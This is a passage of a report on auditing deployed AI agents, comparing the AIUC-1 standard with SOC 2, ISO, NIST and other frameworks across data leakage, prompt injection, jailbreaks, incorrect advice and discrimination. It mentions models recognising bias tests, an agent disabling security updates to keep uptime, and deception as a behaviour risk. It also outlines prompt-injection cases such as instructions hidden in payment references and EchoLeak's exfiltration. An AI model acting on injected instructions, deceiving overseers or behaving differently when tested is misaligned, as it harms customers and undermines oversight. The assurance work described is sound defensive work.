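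The result is stronger evidence against large effects of names on these models than against small ones. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding artificial bias to the triage rankings, and they detected it reliably only when it was fairly large. In hiring, further tests ruled out a ranking penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study, but a penalty of that size could have gone undetected in lending and triage.

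The models could also often tell that they were being tested. When asked the purpose of an undisguised set of identical applications, they called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, and they ranked all the applicants in such sets equally. They also ranked applicants equally when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties do not prove that the models were hiding a preference. However, the ties do make the simplest form of the test uninformative. Vohra and Ravikiran got usable rankings by mixing applicants of different quality and balancing the names across the whole set, and assessors should do the same.

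There is less clinical evidence on deployed products. In the ChatGPT Health test, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of White patients. The data were compatible with anything from a disadvantage of 8 percentage points for White patients to one of 14 points for Black patients, so they do not show whether the tool treats the two groups equally.

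### Cues other than names

A name is a faint signal of race or gender, and stronger or less direct signals can still affect the output. Choukhmane and colleagues added a label such as "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical requests, and GPT-5.2 recommended a larger share of stocks to men. Race labels made essentially no difference. University of Georgia's *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* describes a test of seven chatbots whose advice was sound overall but sometimes varied with the stated race and gender. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) reports an older mortgage test in which the quoted interest rate differed by stated race in 51% of cases with a sparse prompt, and generally less often when the prompt gave more financial details.

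Writing style can also reveal a person's background. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which models made racially biased decisions based on dialect alone. Dialect may matter more than names for the bank's agent, because the agent reads whatever customers type.

The surrounding text can also bring out bias. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of job advertisements for six downloadable models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Wording that hinted at who was unwelcome lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The effect was 0.65 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (every comparison goes the same way). The models are older than those in Vohra and Ravikiran's test, so the result may not apply to newer models, but it suggests that an employer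 could pass a paired test with one advertisement and fail it with another.

### Comparing real outcomes

A paired test shows whether a group marker changes a decision on an otherwise identical case. But a rule that ignores race and sex can still reject one group more often, because real applicants differ in other ways. To detect this, an assessor has to compare actual outcomes across groups. The disparate-impact claims in *Mobley v. Workday* are also about differences in outcomes between groups.

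The simplest measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. Suppose an employer's agent selects 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 42 of 100 from another. The ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70. Under a guideline used in US employment law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, is a sign of possible discrimination. The second group would have needed 48 selections to reach 0.80.

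A low ratio is a reason to investigate, but it isn't proof of discrimination by itself. If the agent selected 6 of 10 people from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio would be even lower, at 0.67, but a difference of two people in groups this small often arises by chance. With 60 of 100 and 42 of 100, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times.

The ratio also depends heavily on how common selection is. The 2004 résumé experiment had a gap of about three percentage points, but its ratio was 0.67 because few applicants in either group got a call. The same gap at a selection rate of 56% would give a ratio of 0.94. If a bank approves 98% of one group's refund requests and 90% of another's, the ratio is still 0.92, although the second group is refused five times as often. The calculation also leaves out people who never apply. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's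 simulations, exclusionary wording discouraged non-White job-seekers from expressing interest.

The financial-advice study shows how much the two methods' results can differ on the same data. The recommended share of diversified stocks was higher for men than for women. About a third of that gap came from the gender label, and the rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. A paired test would detect only the part due to the label, whereas a comparison of outcomes would detect the whole gap without showing its causes. Neither test can settle whether fairness requires a bank to correct for the part that came from the writing.

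Comparing outcomes across groups also requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examined a financial-technology company's loan prices and found racial and gender disparities that differences in risk did not explain, although the pricing algorithm was neutral on its face. US law bars lenders from collecting race and gender information from most applicants for non-mortgage loans, so the researchers had to estimate it. Such estimates may understate racial gaps.

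### Why a language filter would miss it

A filter for offensive language reads one message at a time and checks it for slurs, threats or demeaning remarks. In the example with the ratio of 0.70, the agent could send all 98 rejected applicants the same courteous letter, and the filter would correctly pass every one. The models in Gao and colleagues' test wrote only "yes" or "no", so their answers contained no offensive language for a filter to detect.

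An assessor could test the bank's refund agent for unequal treatment by submitting matched requests that differ in name or dialect and comparing refund rates across groups in the agent's logs. The assessor could not detect unequal refunds from a log of blocked insults, which is evidence only of the agent's politeness.

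## How AIUC-1 turns the five concerns into controls

AIUC-1 addresses all five concerns, but some in much more detail than others. An assessor could test its controls on tool calls with a few requests, whereas discrimination appears mostly as the word "bias" in a list of harmful outputs. Several of the stricter safeguards are optional. AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, filed with the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, reproduces the requirements and controls released on 15 July, so each concern can be compared with the exact wording.

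### Domains, requirements and controls

AIUC-1 has 51 live requirements in six domains, lettered A to F: data and privacy (8), security (10), safety (12), reliability (4), accountability (15) and society (2). The society domain covers misuse for cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

Each requirement is a sentence or two, and beneath it AIUC lists controls under the headings "should" and "may". D003, for example, calls for safeguards that stop tool calls from taking unauthorised actions, reaching restricted information or making decisions beyond their intended scope. The organisation should check and authorise tool calls, limit their rate and value, and log them. It may also require human approval for sensitive calls and review patterns of tool use.

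"Should" is stronger in AIUC-1 than in ISO standards, where "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. *Third-party testing of tool calls*, myctrl.tools' copy of the registry entry for D004, marks D004 as mandatory and its "should" items as "Core". The "may" items correspond to supplemental controls. For example, AIUC's filing describes human approval of sensitive tool calls as supplemental, and D003 lists it under "may".

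Some requirements are themselves optional. The filing treats at least five this way:

- C007, flagging high-risk outputs for human review
- C008, ongoing monitoring across risk categories
- C009, ways for users to give feedback and to pause, stop or redirect the agent
- E013, a quality management system
- E017, documentation of how the system works

In an optional requirement, "should" binds only an organisation that has selected that requirement. Whether other requirements apply depends on the agent's capabilities, architecture and setting. B010, on writing secure code, would presumably not apply to the bank's refund agent. The seller can influence which requirements apply, since *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that its discretion also extends to which tools, data flows and deployment context the audit covers.

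Most controls give examples of safeguards, but an organisation can use a different safeguard that does the same job.

### What changed in 2026

AIUC revises the standard every quarter. According to the *AIUC-1* wiki entry on ai-era.pages.dev, the first-quarter update modified 26 requirements, labelled evidence as legal, technical, operational or third-party, and added a questionnaire that matches requirements to an agent's capabilities. It also merged E007 (approving system changes) into E004 and E014 (transparency reports) into E017. The old numbers remain in the text, marked as retired.

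LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, a summary of the January 2026 version, lists 49 requirements. By July, AIUC had added two more. A008 aims to stop agents from leaking passwords, access keys and other credentials, and B010 promotes secure patterns in the code that agents write. Both are most useful for coding agents, although A008 also covers the credentials any agent needs to connect to other services.

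Several requirement titles also changed between January and July. "Log model activity" became "Log AI system activity", and "Limit AI agent data collection" became "Limit AI agent data access". Both changes are improvements, because a refund cap or a database permission belongs to the system around the model, and an agent can leak data it read but never collected. Neither new requirement deals with incorrect advice or discrimination, the areas the standard covers least.

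AIUC-1 is revised quarterly, so details of the July wording may have changed in October. That month AIUC also joined the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2, in offering an assurance certification (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

### Where each concern appears

The table shows the main requirements for each concern and some of the safeguards under each heading.

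| Concern | Main requirements | Under "should" | Under "may" | Outside test at least every three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | A003 to A006, A008, B009 | Limits on the data an agent can reach; separation of customers' data; safeguards against leaking personal data | Detection of company secrets in outputs | None for leakage alone; D004 covers access to restricted information |
| Prompt injection | B001, B002, B006, D003 | Attack tests; alerts; limits on services and tool calls | Isolated environments for running code; human approval of sensitive calls | B001, D004 |
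| Jailbreaks | B001, B002, B005 | Attack tests; alerts; a filter on inputs | Measurement of the filter's errors | B001 |
| Incorrect advice | C003, C004, D001 | Limits on high-risk advice; blocks on out-of-scope requests; checks on facts and sources | Display of confidence levels | C010, C011, D002 |
| Discrimination | C003 | A filter for biased statements | Monitoring for discriminatory patterns; fairness checks | C010, under "bias" |

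### The refund example, from risk to decision

AIUC's refund example is hypothetical, and AIUC wrote it to illustrate its own standard, so it is close to a best case. The risk is an unauthorised refund or a call to the wrong payment tool. For the bank's agent, the evidence under D003 might look like this:

- D003.1, tool authorisation and validation: a configuration that gives the agent only the look-up and refund tools, and checks the amount and recipient before a refund goes through
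- D003.2, rate or transaction limits: a cap of $100 per refund and two refunds per customer per month
- D003.3, tool-call records: a log of each call
- D003.4, human approval: a member of staff who confirms refunds above $50, if the bank selects this supplemental control

An outside assessor then tests these controls under D004.1. At the bank, the assessor could request a $500 refund, ask for a refund to another account, ask for a stranger's transactions and hide a refund instruction in a payment reference. Five requests for $100 each would test the monthly limit, because a cap on single refunds does not stop repeated requests.

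Suppose two of 200 attempts send money to the wrong account. The bank repairs the recipient check, the assessor makes another 200 attempts, and none succeeds. Even if the repair had changed nothing and the true rate was still 1%, all 200 new attempts would fail about 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). The assessor should therefore inspect the repaired configuration too. If the payment system now compares the recipient with the account that paid the fee, the assessor can test that comparison by sending a few requests directly to the system, regardless of what the model outputs.

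The report also records any conditions on approval and a threshold for monitoring. For example, the bank might let the agent issue refunds of up to $50 for the first three months and suspend it if staff have to reverse more than one refund in a thousand.

The takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant suggests that D003 targets a real weakness. AIUC's examples include checking a tool call's inputs before running it, and Meta blamed the takeover on a failed check of this kind.

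### Data leakage

The leakage controls are strongest where they limit what an agent can access. An organisation should restrict the agent to data relevant to its task, taking into account the user's role (A003), and keep each customer's data separate (A005). Both limits should still hold after a successful prompt injection.

A006 covers personal data in outputs and logs, and its examples are mostly filters that find and remove identifiers. Such a filter has trouble with the bank's agent, which must show a customer her own transactions but not reveal them to anyone else, so the system has to identify who is reading. A003 and A006 also might not stop the agent in Anthropic's example, which worked out salaries by combining facts from several documents it was allowed to read. AIUC's examples deal with access and identifiers, not this kind of inference.

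The wording is weakest in A004, which requires organisations to prevent AI systems from leaking trade secrets and confidential information. The only control under "should" is guidance for users, such as telling employees not to enter proprietary code. Technical controls that detect proprietary information in outputs and monitoring of answers that drew on confidential sources both come under "may". An organisation could therefore meet the core of A004 with a notice to staff, which would not stop an agent from quoting a confidential file to an outsider.

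The leak at Community Bank began when an employee uploaded customers' details to an unauthorised AI application, which no filter on the bank's own agent would have caught. This is a reason to have guidance as well as a technical control, but A004's core includes only the guidance.

Under A008, which is more demanding, an organisation should detect credentials in what users type, keep them out of generated code and store them securely. Keeping them out of logs and conversation histories is only a "may", whereas A006 covers personal data in logs under "should". B009 limits how much an agent outputs, which would help against a user who asks for every row of a table, but almost any limit would let a single account number through.

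None of the eight requirements in Domain A calls for an outside test, although leakage ranked high in surveys more consistently than any other concern. The attack tests in B001 and the tool-call tests in D004 should find some leaks, but they might miss one that involves no attacker and no forbidden tool call, as when a bug let Copilot summarise confidential emails despite a rule against it.

EchoLeak, the attack on Copilot that sent data out through an automatically loaded web address, falls under requirement C006, which is in another domain and covers security flaws in outputs. C006 lists blocking unsafe web addresses as an example under "should". Microsoft already had such a defence, but EchoLeak bypassed it, so the control would have to include testing whether the block can be bypassed.

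### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

B001 requires attack tests at least once a quarter, such as prompt injection, jailbreaking and simulated malicious tool calls. The organisation should also assign someone to fix each finding, with a deadline based on its severity. B001's title describes this as third-party testing, and AIUC counts it as external evaluation. But the controls in B001 don't mention appointing a qualified outside assessor, unlike those in C010 and D004.

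B001 also does not distinguish attacks that a user types from instructions hidden in emails, web pages or payment references, even though hidden instructions succeeded far more often in OpenAI's tests. AIUC suggests that organisations draw on NIST's taxonomy of attacks, which does make this distinction, but the control cites the 2023 edition rather than the 2025 one. A careful assessor would test both kinds of attack, but an assessor who only typed jailbreaks into a chat window would still have results to report.

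B005 requires a filter that checks inputs before they reach the model. Its examples are moderation tools, which look for prohibited content and can therefore miss a politely worded prompt injection. The standard says organisations "may" measure the filter's accuracy, including false alarms and misses, so they need not know how well it works. The quarterly attack tests would provide only part of that information because they do not count legitimate requests that the filter blocked.

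Under B002, the organisation should raise alerts about suspected attacks, log them and update its detection rules every quarter. Detecting attacks before the model processes the input is optional (a "may"), so an alert could arrive after the agent has acted. A late alert would still help the bank block a fraudster who needs a hundred attempts, but it would not prevent the first successful one.

The limits on what an agent can do are better placed. Under "should", B006 lists restrictions on the services an agent can contact and alerts when it tries to exceed them, and D003 lists checks and caps on tool calls. B006 lists sandboxing (running an agent's code in an isolated environment) under "may", along with checking each tool call against the organisation's policy before it runs, although D003's core includes a similar check of the call's inputs.

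E004 requires a named person to approve a change of model, a material change to the agent's instructions, or a change to its guardrails. C002 requires internal tests before such changes go live. E004 doesn't list new tools among these changes, although AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that they should trigger a reassessment.

Ordinary jailbreaks are harder to map to a control, because a tester has to know the company's own rules to recognise one. The standard allows for this through C001, under which the organisation writes its own list of risks, and C012, which requires outside tests of the additional high-risk outputs on that list. The British shop whose chatbot offered 80% off would have had a relevant test if the owner had listed unauthorised discounts as a risk, but probably not otherwise.

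### Incorrect advice

AIUC-1 addresses incorrect advice with three controls. D001 covers hallucinations, C003 includes "high-risk advice" among harmful outputs, and C004 keeps agents away from subjects outside their purpose. Outside assessors test all three at least quarterly under D002, C010 and C011.

Fabrication gets the most attention. Under D001, an organisation should have controls on factual accuracy, such as flagging uncertain answers, and should validate sources, for example by requiring citations. Citations alone would not be enough, because the skin-disease assistant CORA gave some answers that were well cited but wrong.

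AIUC-1 has no control specifically for omissions. An agent can leave out the deadline for a dispute without hallucinating, going off topic or saying anything offensive. This gap is serious for health care, since most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in medical advice were omissions. The controls also don't test what customers or patients do after reading an answer, where the Oxford trial found most of the problems.

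Unsuitable advice fits partly under C003, whose examples are restrictions on high-risk recommendations in sensitive areas, and disclaimers. A restriction is right for a shop's chatbot that starts giving investment tips, but a bank that sells investment advice wants its agent to make recommendations and needs to know whether they suit each client. AIUC also gives "healthcare advice" as an example of an out-of-scope output, which makes sense for a bank but not for a clinic's own agent. The clinic would have to describe dangerous medical errors in its list of risks for C005 to require safeguards against them and C012 to require tests.

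A related problem is that D003 and D004 address unauthorised actions, restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's scope, rather than mistakes in actions the agent is allowed to take. If the agent refunds $53 for a $35 fee, it has used the right tool, paid the right customer and stayed below the $100 cap. The bank would catch the error only if it checked the refund against the original fee. AIUC's filing recommends that financial institutions classify "unauthorized" and "erroneous" actions separately when reporting incidents. Adding erroneous actions to D004 would bring that distinction into the tests.

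### Discrimination

C003 requires safeguards against harmful outputs and lists "bias" as one of six examples, alongside distressed outputs, angry responses, high-risk advice, offensive content and deception. Its "should" control is a content filter, which might block "biased statements". Monitoring for discriminatory patterns and checking outputs for fairness are both "may" controls.

This division puts the weaker safeguard in the core, since a filter that reads one message at a time cannot detect unequal refusals. Monitoring for patterns could detect them, but it is optional.

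C010 requires outside tests for harmful outputs, including bias, at least every three months. AIUC gives ToxiGen as an example of a suitable benchmark. ToxiGen is a collection of toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and researchers use it mainly to test whether software produces or recognises hateful language. An agent could do well on it and still recommend different loans to matched applicants from different groups. C010 allows paired tests and comparisons of outcomes but does not require them. It also does not define bias, name any protected group or set an acceptable difference between groups.

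The word "discriminatory" appears twice in the July controls, in C003 ("discriminatory patterns") and in E002, on failure plans ("discriminatory content"), both times under "may". E012 requires an organisation to identify the laws that apply to it, which could include anti-discrimination law, but AIUC's examples are data-protection laws, sector rules and the EU's AI Act. The organisation could also add unequal treatment to its own list of risks, and C005 and C012 would then apply.

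It is reasonable not to require fairness tests of every agent. A coding agent that repairs a company's software makes no decisions about customers, so a test with matched names would waste money. But an agent that screens job applicants or approves refunds does make decisions about people. In its filing, AIUC itself includes fairness testing, "where relevant", in the evidence it recommends for a financial institution's high-risk uses.

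### Failure plans and logs

E001 to E003 require written plans for when the safeguards fail. E001 covers privacy and security breaches. The organisation should name a person to lead the response and define whom it will notify, how it will repair the damage and how it will preserve evidence. E002 covers outputs that significantly harm customers, and E003 covers hallucinations that cause them substantial financial loss.

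These thresholds exclude smaller errors. Jake Moffatt won C$650.88 from Air Canada, an amount the airline could reasonably have considered insubstantial. If the chatbot had given a thousand passengers the same answer, their losses would have totaled about C$650,000, but a plan that starts only when one customer loses a lot would still have missed the error. The written controls under E003 cover telling customers, explaining corrections and freezing or adjusting the system, but they do not mention how the company would find other customers who received the same wrong answer.

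Finding them would require logs. Under E015, an organisation should record details such as inputs, processing steps and outputs, and store the logs with suitable access controls and retention periods. The exposed Sears records, which included complete chat logs, show why the storage control belongs in the core.

The AIUC-1 control that spells out more detailed records is optional ("may"), although AIUC recommended records of this kind to the Financial Stability Board. These records include the inputs and results of each tool call, tasks that one agent passed to another, and human approvals. Protection that would reveal whether someone had altered or deleted entries is also optional. D003 partly makes up for this, since tracking all tool calls is one of its core examples.

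Two concerns can also conflict over what logs should contain. Removing names and other identifiers, as A006 suggests, reduces the harm if the logs leak, but it also removes information that an assessor could use to check whether the bank's agent refunds some groups less often. The bank could store group data separately under stricter access controls, but AIUC-1 offers no guidance on this.

### Quarterly tests without a pass rate

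The published controls set no maximum failure rate for any of the quarterly tests, and they don't specify how many attempts a tester makes or how skilled the attacker has to be. For D004, myctrl.tools lists the expected evidence as a report on the risks tested, the method, the findings, and the progress and deadlines of repairs. A report of serious failures with a timetable for fixing them would fit that description. AIUC's review of the audit determines whether an agent with such a report could still get a certificate. LatticeFlow's page has a place for pass-or-fail tests of each control, but LatticeFlow had not yet defined any for the January version.

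The only performance figure in the July text is an example in E004, where a 10% change in test results might need approval. An organisation can use this figure to decide when to look again, but it doesn't define what result is good enough.

The number of attempts matters as much as the pass rate. If an attack works 1% of the time and attempts are independent, a tester who makes 30 attempts has a 74% chance of seeing no successes. The tester would need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Two agents could therefore both have reports with no successful attacks, even though one was tested with ten times as many attempts.

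AIUC has a reasonable case for flexibility. In its filing, it argues that evidence should be proportionate to risk and opposes universal numerical thresholds for deciding which uses of AI are material or critical. The same reasoning applies to pass rates. A 1% attack success rate might be tolerable for an agent that reads public web pages but unacceptable for one that sends wire transfers. A fixed pass rate would also mean little without a fixed set of attacks, because a seller could meet it by choosing easy ones. But a fixed set would soon be out of date. AIUC also warns that reliance on a few testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence", where many institutions trust the same flawed test.

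Human approval has drawbacks that could justify leaving it optional. A bank that required a person to confirm every $35 refund would lose much of the agent's benefit, and staff who approve hundreds of routine requests a day may stop reading them. AIUC's filing presents prior approval as one of several options, along with transaction limits, approval by two people and automated monitoring. Leaving sandboxing optional could also be reasonable, since it matters most for agents that run code.

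The objection is that so much choice makes certificates hard to compare. The audited organisation writes its own list of risks and chooses its supplemental controls, so a buyer may see the same certificate on two refund agents even though one has human approval, tamper-evident logs and fairness checks and the other has none of these. Published results might not help much either, because B003 calls for limits on the public release of technical details, including performance metrics, and E017, on documenting the system, is optional. A seller could still share its test results under a confidentiality agreement, and a buyer would be wise to ask for them.

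Flexibility is a reason to let organisations choose different pass rates, but not to leave the rate unstated. In AIUC's refund example, the report records its acceptance criteria, so requiring organisations to fix the pass mark and the number of attempts before each test would add little to what AIUC already recommends. AIUC also matches requirements to an agent's capabilities, so it could make some of the "may" items part of the core for certain agents, such as fairness checks for agents that make decisions about people and detection of confidential information for agents that can read a company's private files.

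## What general security and AI frameworks require for the same concerns

Many companies that build or buy agents already undergo SOC 2 or ISO audits, which cover some of their concerns about agents. The older security frameworks have detailed requirements on access, logs and suppliers, which help prevent data leakage and limit the damage from prompt injection. But they contain nothing on discrimination and very little on incorrect advice. The frameworks written for AI cover both, mostly by having organisations evaluate the risk and record the result.

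### Criteria, controls and suggested actions

In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm assesses a company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the company decides whether to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company writes its own controls to meet each criterion. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period of months.

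ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to assess its information-security risks and choose controls for them. The company then compares its choices with the 93 controls in Annex A and must justify any it leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same method to AI, and its own Annex A has 38 controls for areas such as impact assessment, testing, data and suppliers.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework lists outcomes under four headings: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Its 2024 generative AI profile suggests actions for twelve risks, including confabulation (confident false statements), data privacy, information security and harmful bias.

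The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) lists steps for auditing each control in the alliance's AI Controls Matrix. This edition is for companies that develop models. HITRUST introduced two AI assessments in 2024. One adds as many as 44 security requirements to a regular HITRUST assessment and can lead to a certificate. The other has 51 requirements on broader AI risk management and leads only to a report.

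The table gives the most relevant criteria and controls for each concern. A dash means that the framework has no specific requirement.

| Concern | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework | CSA matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leakage | CC6.1, CC6.7; C1.1 if the company adds confidentiality | 5.15, 8.3, 8.12 | A.5.2, A.7.2, A.7.3 | Measure 2.10 | AIS-08, AIS-10 |
| Incorrect advice | PI1.4, if the company adds processing integrity | – | A.6.2.4, A.6.2.6 | Measure 2.3, 2.5 | AIS-10 |
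| Jailbreaks | CC4.1, CC7.2, in general terms | 8.16, 8.29, in general terms | A.6.2.4, in general terms | Measure 2.7 | AIS-09 |
| Prompt injection | CC6.3, CC7.2, in general terms | 8.2, 8.29, in general terms | A.6.2.4, in general terms | Measure 2.7 | AIS-09, AIS-11 |
| Discrimination | – | – | A.5.4, A.5.5 | Measure 2.11 | AIS-04 |

### Data leakage

SOC 2 requires a company to restrict access to protected information (CC6.1) and to restrict the transmission, movement and removal of information (CC6.7). ISO/IEC 27001 has similar controls on access (5.15 and 8.3) and one on preventing data leakage (8.12). Companies often meet 8.12 with software that monitors email, uploads and removable drives. Such software might have stopped the Community Bank employee who uploaded customers' Social Security numbers to an outside AI application. It would be less likely to detect the bank's own agent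 showing one customer another's transactions, because the chat is an approved channel and account data belongs in it.

ISO/IEC 42001 offers less on leakage than one might expect from an AI standard. NIST hosts a table that pairs its own framework with the final draft of the ISO standard; Microsoft supplied the table, according to NIST's *Crosswalk Documents*. The table pairs Measure 2.10, under which an organisation examines and documents an AI system's privacy risk, with four ISO controls. These cover the impact assessment process (A.5.2), alignment with other company policies (A.2.3), data for developing the system (A.7.2) and the acquisition of data (A.7.3).

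The two data controls mainly concern the data used to build an AI system, but the bank's agent would leak records it looked up during a conversation. An auditor would therefore depend on the impact assessment having covered such a leak, or on the bank's ordinary security policies. This is one reason for a company to adopt the two ISO standards together.

### Incorrect advice

SOC 2 deals with accuracy only in its optional processing integrity category, where PI1.4 requires a system to deliver output completely, accurately and on time, according to its specifications. A company that leaves this category out can get a clean report on an agent that regularly misstates the deadline for a dispute. ISO/IEC 27001 protects the integrity of stored information, so it would cover tampering with the bank's terms but not a model misquoting them.

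The NIST framework goes further by calling for evidence that a system is valid and reliable (Measure 2.5) and for evidence gathered in conditions similar to those of actual use (Measure 2.3). A health company that tested its agent only on medical exam questions would fall short of Measure 2.3, since the Oxford trial found that exam scores were a poor predictor of how the public would do. Measure 2.2 adds that evaluations with human subjects should represent the relevant population, though the framework sets no pass mark for any of these measures.

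Measure 3.3 calls for a process for users to report problems and appeal a system's outcomes. Such a process would suit cases like Jake Moffatt's dispute with Air Canada, because by appealing he would also have told the airline that its chatbot was wrong. The table Microsoft supplied pairs Measure 3.3 with ISO/IEC 42001's controls on user documentation (A.8.2), external reporting (A.8.3) and communication of incidents (A.8.4).

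The ISO/IEC 42001 control closest to testing is A.6.2.4, on verification and validation. The organisation decides what to test and what counts as success, so an auditor can confirm that the bank followed its own test plan even if the plan never checked for omitted deadlines. The generative AI profile is more specific about fabrication and suggests checking the sources and citations in a system's outputs.

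### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Neither SOC 2 nor ISO/IEC 27001 names these attacks, but a company can test for them under SOC 2's criterion on evaluating controls (CC4.1) or ISO/IEC 27001's control on security testing (8.29). The frameworks' rules on malicious software (CC6.8 and 8.7) fit less well, because a hidden instruction in a payment reference is ordinary text. Evidence that antivirus software works properly therefore doesn't show whether the agent would follow such an instruction.

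Measure 2.7 in the NIST framework requires an organisation to evaluate and document security and resilience. The generative AI profile describes direct and indirect prompt injection and suggests testing for them. The table on NIST's site matches Measure 2.7 with seven ISO/IEC 42001 controls, covering subjects such as roles, policies, impact assessment and design documents. It leaves out A.6.2.4, the control that an attack test would most naturally fall under. A company using the table to plan its audits could therefore collect documents for all seven controls without running an attack test on the agent.

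The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) matrix is the most specific of these frameworks. Its AIS-09 control requires an organisation to validate, filter, modify or block hostile input. The auditor checks that the model's developer regularly runs attack tests, including attacks in several languages and in images or other media, and uses the findings to improve its filters. The auditor also checks for metrics on how well the filters work. AIUC-1 makes these metrics optional. The CSA does not say what the metrics should show.

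AIS-11 is the control written for agents, and its full text is "Establish security boundaries for agents." For a model developer, the auditor looks at the model's refusals, its output filters and the documentation of its limits. The bank's refund cap is not part of the model, so this evidence does not cover it.

HITRUST's AI security assessment also covers prompt injection. Because the AI requirements are added to a full security assessment, the same assessor examines the filters and the access rules behind them, which is a practical advantage for a hospital.

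### Discrimination

No SOC 2 criterion or ISO/IEC 27001 control concerns unequal treatment of customers, because both frameworks are meant to protect information and systems. An agent can discriminate without any failure of security, so a clean SOC 2 report is not evidence to a buyer that the agent treats customers equally.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess an AI system's effects on individuals and groups (A.5.4) and on society (A.5.5). Measure 2.11 of the NIST framework calls for evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The framework's generative AI profile suggests measuring performance across demographic groups, which is closer to the paired tests and outcome comparisons that can detect unequal refunds.

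The ISO wording leaves more room for a weak answer. A bank could write in its impact assessment that the agent is unlikely to discriminate because it never sees a customer's race, even though every conversation includes names and dialect that can indicate race. An auditor with some knowledge of fairness testing would ask for refund rates by group. An auditor who checked only that the assessment existed and that a manager had signed it would accept the bank's answer.

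Under control AIS-04, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors sample a developer's models and confirm that each was assessed for bias before release. Under control A&A-06, auditors check that repair plans prioritize serious problems such as discriminatory outcomes, and that someone retested the repaired model. Both checks apply to the model alone, so they may miss unequal treatment caused by the bank's refund policy or its instructions to the agent. HITRUST covers bias in its risk-management assessment but not in its certifiable security assessment.

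### Evidence that serves several audits

Much of the evidence for these frameworks overlaps. For instance, the bank can give its SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 auditors the same signed access review, in which managers periodically confirm who still needs which permissions. It can also give both auditors the same encryption settings, supplier checks, logs and incident plans.

| Evidence | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 27001 | ISO/IEC 42001 | What to add for an agent |
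|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access reviews | CC6.2, CC6.3 | 5.18, 8.2 | No specific control | Each agent's identity, tools and responsible person |
| Encryption | CC6.1, CC6.7 | 8.24 | No specific control | Stored prompts, memory and conversations |
| Supplier checks | CC9.2 | 5.19 to 5.22 | A.10.3 | The model's provider, outside tools and notice of model changes |
| Logs | CC7.2 | 8.15, 8.16 | A.6.2.8 | Tool calls, retrieved text and the person the agent acted for |
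| Incident plans | CC7.4 | 5.24, 5.26 | A.8.4 | A way to stop the agent and cancel its credentials |

Under A&A-02 in the Cloud Security Alliance's matrix, an auditor can use existing SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 reports as evidence of independent assessment. The auditor then has to confirm that those audits covered the environments where the developer trains and runs its models, that they happen at least once a year, and that they account for material changes.

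Reusing an existing audit report for an agent most often goes wrong because the report's scope doesn't include the agent. Suppose the bank's SOC 2 report covers January to June and describes its mobile app and payment system. If the refund agent went live in August, the report can be entirely accurate and still not apply to the agent.

The five kinds of evidence also differ in how much they show about an agent. Encryption needs the least adjustment, because the bank manages its keys the same way whoever reads the data. It also helps the least against a manipulated agent, since the agent receives the data already decrypted. Logs need the most adjustment, because an ordinary access log has one field for the user and none for intent. Kotz, writing for two industry coalitions that responded to NIST, asks for durable records that separate what a person intended from what an agent did.

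### The allied guidance and its five risk categories

On 1 May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries published joint advice on agents, which CISA (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, announced the same day. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is the full text, written with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies. It sorts the risks of agents by where they arise:

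- Privilege risks come from agents with more access than their task needs, or from attackers who steal an agent's identity.
- Design and configuration risks come from choices made before launch, such as checking an agent's permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour risks include shortcuts, misread instructions, deception and obedience to an attacker. An agent told to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.
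- Structural risks come from the connections between agents and tools, through which one error can spread.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct what caused an action.

This scheme covers four of the five enterprise concerns. Prompt injection and jailbreaks fall under behaviour, leaks fall under several headings, and false answers fall under accountability, as an accuracy problem. Discrimination has no heading, although the agencies tell operators to monitor an agent's outputs for signs of bias. The behaviour category could also include the agent that deleted too many emails because it misread an instruction, a failure that fits none of the five concerns well.

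The agencies recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and consider whether a simpler solution would do. The bank's refund agent reads account data and moves money, so it is unlikely to qualify. But the same document also gives advice for agents that take high-impact actions, such as requiring human approval first. Presumably, low-risk work is the default and the stricter controls are for organisations that go beyond it. That default no longer describes practice, since many of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey handled confidential or sensitive material.

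Some of the advice is more specific than the corresponding controls in the general frameworks. Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete them. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. An assessor could check the write restriction in a few minutes by having the agent try to change a log entry.

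### A valid login with an injected instruction

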